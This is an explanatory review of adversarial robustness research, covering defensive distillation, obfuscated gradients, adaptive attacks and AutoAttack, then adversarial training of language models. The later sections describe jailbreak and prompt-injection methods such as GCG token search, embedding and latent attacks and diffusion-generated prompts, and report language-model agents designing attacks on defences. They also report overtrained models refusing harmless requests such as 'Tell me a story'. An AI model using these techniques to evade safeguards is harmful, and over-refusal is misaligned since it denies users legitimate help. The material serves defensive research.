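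| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |

NuAT penalises differences between clean and attacked scores across a whole batch, and LIET is designed to keep label information out of the perturbations. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. They easily surpass plain PGD, but averaging the weights adds six points to PGD for almost no extra time, so the fair comparison is with PGD plus weight averaging, in the second row. By that standard, one-step training now matches PGD at 8/255. Pan's method is 0.04 points behind on CIFAR-10, well within the variation between seeds, and slightly ahead on the other two datasets, in a little over half the time. The resets were never triggered on those two datasets, so the lead there comes from the penalties.

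Those results are all for 8/255, and the evidence at larger budgets is less favourable. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, N-FGSM trailed ten-step PGD by 1.2 points at 4/255, 3.2 at 8/255 and 4.5 at 16/255. Adding NuAT's penalty to N-FGSM nearly closed the gap at 8/255 (51.1% against 51.3%), but one-step training still trailed at 16/255 (29.2% against 32.2%). Even these figures overstate the one-step networks' robustness, because AutoAttack reduced N-FGSM's accuracy at 16/255 from 27.7% to 19.0%.

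## How weak attacks made defences look strong

Networks trained on one-step attacks learned to produce misleading gradients, which made those attacks fail. From 2015, researchers also published defences that blocked the attacker's gradients, often unintentionally, and tested them with attacks that needed those gradients. The defences did well in these tests but failed once someone adapted the attack.

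### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. A large network labels the training images with its own probabilities, and a smaller one learns from those labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same size and using a high temperature. The temperature $T$ is a constant in the softmax, the formula that turns a network's raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

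$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Networks normally use $T=1$. If two labels have scores of 5 and 0, their probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at $T=1$, but 51.2% and 48.8% at $T=100$. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images and keep its probabilities as new labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those labels, at the same temperature.
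4. Set the temperature back to 1 before using the second network.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help. The new labels record that a badly written 7 looks a bit like a 1, which should stop the second network from fitting each image too tightly. A high temperature also makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They expected this lower sensitivity to remain after step 4, since the weights stay the same.

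They tested the defence with the saliency map attack, allowing it to change up to 112 input values, and made 900 attempts on each network.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.4 points. Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients an attacker would use. After distillation at $T=100$, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They read this as a sign that the network had become smoother.

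#### Why the gradients vanished

Training at $T=100$ divides every score by 100, so the network learns scores about 100 times larger to make up for it. Step 4 then removes the division but leaves the large scores in place. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the total size of the scores averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

A lead of 5 over another label becomes a lead of about 500, and the other label's probability drops from 0.7% to about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. In 2013, saturated sigmoids had stalled the gradient attack on small networks in much the same way.

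Step 4 can't have made the network any harder to fool, because dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which one is largest. The second network gives every image the same label at $T=1$ as at $T=100$. Any real robustness would have to come from training on the new labels.

#### How the defence fell

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner repaired the saliency map attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the scores by $T$ before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack reached its target label on 96.4% of MNIST images at $T=100$, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, though they warn that they had tuned it for distilled networks. The repaired attack also needed less computation than the original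 because it no longer searched over pairs of pixels.

The same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) offered new evidence for the defence in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 fooled their ordinary MNIST network 88.03% of the time, but fooled the network distilled at $T=100$ less than 1.5% of the time. However, FGSM needs the gradient, which distillation had rounded to zero. Even when the scores were divided by $T$ to fix the rounding, FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A defender who tested only with FGSM would therefore have kept believing in the defence even after this fix.

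Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which works on the raw scores, followed in August. It succeeded on every image, on both datasets and in all three norms. The original saliency map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the temperature had almost no effect on the size of the change the new attack needed (the correlation was −0.05). Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and transferring them to the defended network.

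They concluded that distillation had added almost no value, which is a little too harsh for CIFAR-10. The average change the attack needed to reach a random target class rose from 0.013 to 0.023 in L-infinity distance and from 0.33 to 0.60 in L2 distance. But an L-infinity change of 0.023 is only about six brightness levels, which is within the usual limit of eight.

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks, including a targeted version of the gradient sign method, also defeat distillation.

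The same thing can happen outside deep learning. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied support vector machines with an RBF kernel. At a distance of $d = 0.1$ from a stored example, the kernel $e^{-\gamma d^2}$ is 0.37 for $\gamma = 10^2$ and about $10^{-44}$ for $\gamma = 10^4$. With the larger value, the score is flat over wide areas, and a gradient attack gets stuck or moves away from the boundary. They recommended choosing a large $\gamma$ as a defence, but their evidence supports this only against gradient descent, which they stopped after 30 steps.

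### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 most new defences were being tested with iterative attacks, and many still held up. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that the designer builds in. They describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way to overcome each.

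Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a brightness of 0.66 with the digits 1111110000. Nothing changes until the brightness passes 0.7, when a seventh 1 appears, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The remedy is to run the defence normally in the forward computation and put a smooth approximation in its place in the backward one. If the defence is a filter $g$ that leaves images nearly unchanged, the attacker can pretend that it does nothing:

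$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}.$$

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. One defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x)),$$

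where each $t_j$ is one random transformation. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes an image through many rounds of computation, for instance to search for a similar "clean" image. Differentiating through all the rounds gives gradients too small or too large to use. The attacker can instead write the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the defence does not change $h(z)$, and then search over $z$.

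| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Dataset | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered and stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
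| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

The budgets differ from row to row, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. One of the six, local intrinsic dimensionality, was a way to study and detect adversarial examples, and its inventors said they had not intended it as a defence.

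Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, had been tested with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each of many steps reduced its accuracy to zero. Thermometer encoding had been tested with an iterative attack, but one poorly suited to it. Combined with adversarial training against that attack, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy, but a better attack reduced this to 30%. Plain PGD training gives higher accuracy than that, so the encoding had made adversarial training worse.

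#### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect the attack:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack that loses to a single step has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the image entirely.
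- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

Results in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding showed the second sign, that transferred examples lowered accuracy more than a white-box attack did. Transferred examples cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. Distilled networks showed the same sign.

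The signs can prove that an evaluation is bad, but an evaluation that shows none of them may still be bad. Athalye and colleagues say that their list may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers still came to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network, and that some cases of obfuscation pass it.

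Athalye and colleagues also object to defences that rely on the attacker taking a limited number of steps. A network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the attack succeeds on both.

### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using everything known about it. The share of defence papers that included one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and got past every one. Most of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, but they often reused one from work on an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

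One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another. The designers intended this, because it deprives attackers of a useful gradient. They combined the defence with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD, but the loss only fluctuated. They then averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to estimate the overall slope of the loss, and 100 steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

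That attack needs two million evaluations per image, so the original tests of this defence had used too little computation. Other defences looked strong because the attacks pursued the wrong goal. One method flags an image as adversarial if adding noise changes the network's scores in an unusual way. It can detect PGD, which pushes the network to abnormally high confidence, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which stops abnormally close to the decision boundary. Its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make the attacked image's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged none of the attacked images, a lower rate than for ordinary images.

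A third defence was so random that it misclassified any given test image 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image until the defence misclassified it.

Most of the successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

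### AutoAttack

A month later Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published a test that anyone could run without making any choices. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, runs four attacks one after another, each on the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong labels, for 100 iterations each.
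3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again with nine targets and 100 iterations each.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Ordinary PGD uses a step size chosen in advance, and a poor choice can make a network look robust. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding better points, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

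The loss in the second attack deals with the trick that made distillation look good. Write $z_y$ for the correct label's score and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores. The untargeted version is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 5, the loss is −3/5 = −0.6. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.6, but would make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero.

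Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published models and found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop was more than ten points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, the original paper had used 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or 36,000 passes per image, and reported an accuracy only 0.03 points below AutoAttack's.

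The next table gives the accuracy that each attack left on four CIFAR-10 networks when run alone, and the accuracy under all four together.

| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Free training | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.64% | 43.44% | 51.95% | 41.47% |
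| FGSM from a random start | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The adversarially trained networks lost three to five points, and k-winners-take-all lost 34. FAB did not lower the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy at all, while Square Attack lowered it the most because it needs no gradient. This is why it helps to combine different kinds of attack. On another network in the study, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted version reduced it to zero.

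AutoAttack runs 1,900 iterations on an image that survives its first three attacks, and Square Attack then makes 5,000 queries, each a forward computation. For a model with 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the 5,000 surviving test images alone require 9.5 million iterations and 25 million queries. Still, Croce and Hein say that AutoAttack takes about as much computation as the defences' designers had used on average for their own tests, so most of those designers could have obtained more accurate figures with the same computation.

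### RobustBench and the limits of a fixed test

AutoAttack became the standard test of RobustBench, the public ranking. RobustBench's maintainers run the test themselves instead of accepting submitted figures, and they restrict which models can enter. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works on all of them. They accept that the rules may bias the ranking, and promise to relax them if a reliable test appears.

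The k-winners-take-all results show why a fixed test needs rules like these. AutoAttack left the defence with 18.50% accuracy, while an attack built specifically for it left 0.16%. The two networks may not be identical, since their published accuracies differ slightly. AutoAttack showed that the defence was weak but still overestimated its robustness.

Designers can also tune their defences to a fixed test, so a new defence could end up suited to stopping those four attacks in particular. RobustBench therefore invites outside researchers to attack the listed models, and shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found next to AutoAttack's figure. It also flags models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, the outside figures were at most 0.06 points lower, which is reassuring, although the outside attack was closely related to AutoAttack. The rules also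 leave some room for judgement, since they admit MeanSparse despite its zero-gradient bands.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles a combination of attacks to use instead of AutoAttack's fixed set of four.

### Can AI agents break defences unaided?

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which is one reason so many defences are not properly tested. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether a language model could design such attacks alone. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on the paper, had written in 2020 that these attacks could not be automated.

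The benchmark gives the model a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. The researchers started with 612,495 papers and found 211 defences with suitable code, but could get only 46 to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 tidy versions of known defences, written as exercises for a self-study course.

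General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages. It gets the defence running, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM to check that the gradient gives a useful direction for an attack, and then extends FGSM into an iterative attack.

| Model | Defence runs | Differentiable | FGSM works | Iterative attack works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
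| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the 51 real implementations, breaking 11 (21%). On the exercises it broke 13 of 24, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 (75%). The model calls cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to get 20 of the 51 defences running in the required form, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow library. The agent never found a fix when the gradient existed but was misleading, which is the part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues had said needs an expert. Giving the model a published attack on the same defence didn't help much.

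These scores are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Carlini and colleagues noted at the time that agents' scores on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. The eleven automatic breaks are already evidence against the strongest form of the 2020 claim, though most were against defences that a standard attack could beat once the code worked.

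### What cheap tests are still good for

Fast attacks are still useful, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, however little computation it took. To show that a defence works, a defender has to show that every permitted attack fails, which no list of attacks can do. It therefore makes sense to run the fast attacks first. AutoAttack works this way within a single evaluation, skipping its other three attacks on any image where the first succeeds.

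Croce and Hein present even AutoAttack as a minimal test that any new defence should pass. How many overstated accuracies a faster test would find depends a good deal on its loss function. In their study, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 passes per image, and by itself it measured a lower accuracy than the published one for 21 of the 49 models. The version with the rescaling-invariant loss takes up to 900 passes and measured a lower accuracy for 45.

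## Adversarial training of language models

In 2013, a single adversarial image could take up to 3,000 passes through the model to make, which limited adversarial training to small experiments. A decade later, researchers who wanted to train language models against attacks had the same problem on a larger scale, because the best-known automated attack on text runs the model about 256,000 times to produce one adversarial prompt.

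The attacks come in two main kinds. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email.

### Why gradients help less with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the gradient with respect to the embeddings, just as with pixels. But a slightly changed embedding almost never matches any token's embedding, whereas a pixel changed from 0.50 to 0.51 is still valid.

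Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the prompt contains the first. A gradient step of length 0.1 might lead to (0.06, 0.08). The first token is still the nearest, so rounding to a real token undoes the step. Switching to the third token requires moving a distance of 1, and the gradient's linear approximation may be badly wrong that far away.

Automated token search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on many candidates to see which works best. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches this way for a short string to append to a request. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that it uses 500 steps of 512 queries each for a string of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ such strings,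 so the search tries only a tiny fraction of them.

R2D2, published by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in 2024, was the first training method to get useful robustness from token search. It trained on about 64,000 attacked prompts. Running GCG at full strength on that many prompts would have taken about 16 billion model evaluations, so R2D2 ran only five search steps at a time and did not refresh its attacks at every weight update.

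### Attacking the embeddings directly

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, dropped the requirement that the attack be text. During training, their attacker adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. If $E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the request $x$ and $\hat{y}$ for a harmful response, each step is

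$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

This is a targeted version of the image attacks, run for ten steps. For the three largest models, $\varepsilon$ was between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. Users can't type the perturbed embeddings into a chat window, so the experiment's success depended on whether robustness to them would carry over to real prompts.

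The main method, called CAT, then updates the weights to lower a loss with three terms:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The first term makes a refusal $y$ more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful response less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$, because a model trained only to refuse can end up refusing everything. The second term has no lower bound and tended to dominate training in early experiments, so Xhonneux and colleagues largely switched off each of the first two terms once it passed a threshold. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It discourages the model from drifting too far from the original model by comparing their probabilities.

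#### How much computation this saves

Xhonneux and colleagues count forward and backward passes separately, which gives 2,570 passes for one R2D2 attack and 20 for one embedding attack. Over a whole training run, the totals are 165.6 million for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The paper's headline 299-fold reduction is for CAPO, and CAT's reduction is about 708-fold. Part of CAT's reduction comes from training on fewer attacked prompts, about 6,200 compared with R2D2's 64,000.

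The saving in GPU time is much smaller. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on a single A100 GPU, against 3.2 seconds for one of their own. At that speed, R2D2's 2,000 updates would have taken 871 GPU-hours. According to *MixAT* (2025), R2D2's actual run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, and CAT took about a tenth of that, 13 GPU-hours, on a model of the same size. The count of computations includes a search at every R2D2 update, but R2D2 doesn't search at every update, which probably explains some of the difference between the two savings.

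#### Attack success and usefulness

The experiments covered five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The next table gives results for four of them on 40 harmful requests. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. MT-Bench scores ordinary answers out of ten. The last column gives results for 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones.

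| Model | Training | GCG succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | PAIR succeeds | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
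| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | Embedding attacks | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

So robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text, at least against token search. It carries over less reliably to rewritten requests, and CAT barely helped Mistral against PAIR. The gains came from training on the attacks, since the same kind of fine-tuning without them changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points in either direction. To check for masked gradients, Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on $\delta$, and the embedding attack then broke every model.

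Standard knowledge tests can easily miss the loss of usefulness because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation. A model may refuse far more often with the template than without it. R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked politely, and polite phrasing also got it to answer a harmful request. It had partly learned to refuse requests based on their grammatical form. On 5,700 multiple-choice questions asked with the template, it refused 308 and the Zephyr model trained on embedding attacks refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

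Xhonneux and colleagues also tried training with a single attack step as large as the whole budget, much like training with FGSM. This lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, at least as much as training with ten steps did, but harmed usefulness slightly more. They tested this version only against GCG. A multi-step embedding attack would have been a more informative test, given what one-step training did to image classifiers.

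### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training changes the model's hidden activations instead of its input. Szegedy and colleagues had already attacked hidden layers in 2013. Proponents argue that deeper layers of a language model represent more abstract features, so a small change there might stand in for many different prompts.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used PGD to perturb four layers spread through the network, each with its own L2 budget. The perturbations pushed the model towards a particular harmful response, whereas earlier latent training had only pushed it away from the desired one. On Llama 3 8B, training against both latent and embedding attacks reduced PAIR's success rate to 3.3%, compared with 14.3% after plain refusal training and 8.9% for the original model.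 GCG's success rate was 0.9%, compared with 3.9% after refusal training. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, though it lost about 2.5 points on a knowledge test.

On Llama 2, the method used over 700 times fewer forward and backward computations than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. CAT's reduction in GPU-hours was also smaller than its reduction in computations. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand.

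*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute further by calculating the latent attack on a smaller, pruned copy of the model. So far, this method has been tested only on language models used as classifiers, which is an easier setting than open-ended answers.

### Mixing text attacks with embedding attacks

*MixAT* trains on rewritten requests, which embedding attacks alone may miss, in about half of its batches. Another language model paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the embedding attack then perturbs the paraphrase. Paraphrasing takes little computation because it involves no search.

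The following results are for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests. A request counts as broken if any of seven kinds of attack succeeds on it, and asking directly counts as one of the seven. XSTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Training | Estimated cost | Requests broken | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
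| CAT | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some token search | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Using GCG for a tenth of the training attacks, with a fifth of its usual steps, made training about seven times as expensive. Latent training cost about $8 but was hard to tune on this model. With one setting, attacks still succeeded on 97.5% of requests. Another lowered that to 52.5% but severely damaged the model's general knowledge.

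As with images, it helped to generate new attacks during training. Using a fixed set of attacks generated from the original model roughly doubled the share of requests on which an attack succeeded, for both Zephyr and Llama 3. MixAT balanced safety and usefulness less well on Llama 3, where the trained model answered only 40% of the XSTest questions.

### No agreed budget and no single correct answer

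All these methods borrow the min-max objective from image classifiers, but two of its ingredients do not have good equivalents in text.

The first is the budget, which for images can be made small enough to leave the correct label unchanged. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording or a translation can preserve it, so no distance between token strings separates edits that change the meaning from edits that don't. In embedding training, $\varepsilon$ is tuned for good results and gives little information about what a real attacker may do. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set $\varepsilon$ to infinity and limited only the number of steps.

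The other is the label. Hu and colleagues point out that adversarial training normally asks a classifier to keep its label when the input changes slightly, while safety training asks a language model to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. Many different responses are acceptable, and many different responses are harmful. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so an attack success rate means little without some measure of usefulness beside it. (A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label gets 10%.)

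Researchers also usually rely on another language model to judge whether a response was harmful. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote responses that stay on the topic of a harmful request but contain nothing usable, and found that automated judges often flagged them as harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successful attacks their judge recorded were false alarms. Judges can also miss harmful responses. A language model's measured robustness can therefore be too low or too high, unlike an image classifier's measured robust accuracy, which can only be too high.

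### Does the robustness hold?

Hu and colleagues tested these methods most directly. They noticed that trained models could resist an elaborate optimised string but still comply with a request that was translated or put in the past tense. Embedding attacks search near the training prompts, so they miss these reworded ones. To find more of them, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order. Given a harmful response, the model generates prompts that might naturally have come before it.

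They tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests with five attacks, three of which appear in the table. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion-generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with token search | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |
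| Hu and colleagues' method | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% |

In the MixAT paper, attacks succeeded on 15% of requests against the same model trained using MixAT with token search. The requests and the judge differed, but most of the increase to 77% comes from one attack that nobody had trained against. Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, applies embedding attacks to diffusion-generated prompts. Its lead comes almost entirely from the attack that supplied its training data, so the lead might be smaller against a different new attack.

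Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, adapting the attack to each, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Three of the twelve were models trained on attacks or harmful examples prepared in advance. Prompt injections had a reported success rate of 2% against one of them, Meta-SecAlign, but an adaptive search raised it to 96%. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the other two. Nasr and colleagues did not test CAT or latent training, and they note that with images, only training on attacks optimised during that training gave real robustness.

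People are still unusually good at attacking language models, whereas a short gradient program beats any person at attacking image classifiers. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) had earlier found that experts who spread a request over several turns did better against four defences than six automated attacks did.

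Two results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested training a model to keep its activations the same when a jailbreak is wrapped around a request. An attacker trained from scratch against each defended model succeeded on 1% of requests for GPT-OSS-20B, down from 94%, and on none for Qwen3-8B, down from 100%. The test used only one type of attacker, which differed from the type that broke MixAT.

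The other result, from *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), is for prompt injection. *SecPO* calls adversarial training of language models "extremely expensive", but searches for text attacks anyway. For each training example, an attacker model tried up to 240 injections, and training used the strongest. Chen and colleagues also changed the loss, which in Meta-SecAlign had kept the model close to its undefended behaviour on attacked inputs. With 800 attempts per task, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the new model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model showed no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks. Chen and colleagues released their attacks so that others can train on them without repeating the search. Prompt injection may also be the easier problem, because the model can learn to ignore all instructions from a marked source without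 judging whether they are harmful.

### What developers use

The developers who have described their adversarial training in most detail use text attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind reported that it adversarially fine-tuned Gemini against prompt injections and combined this with other defences.

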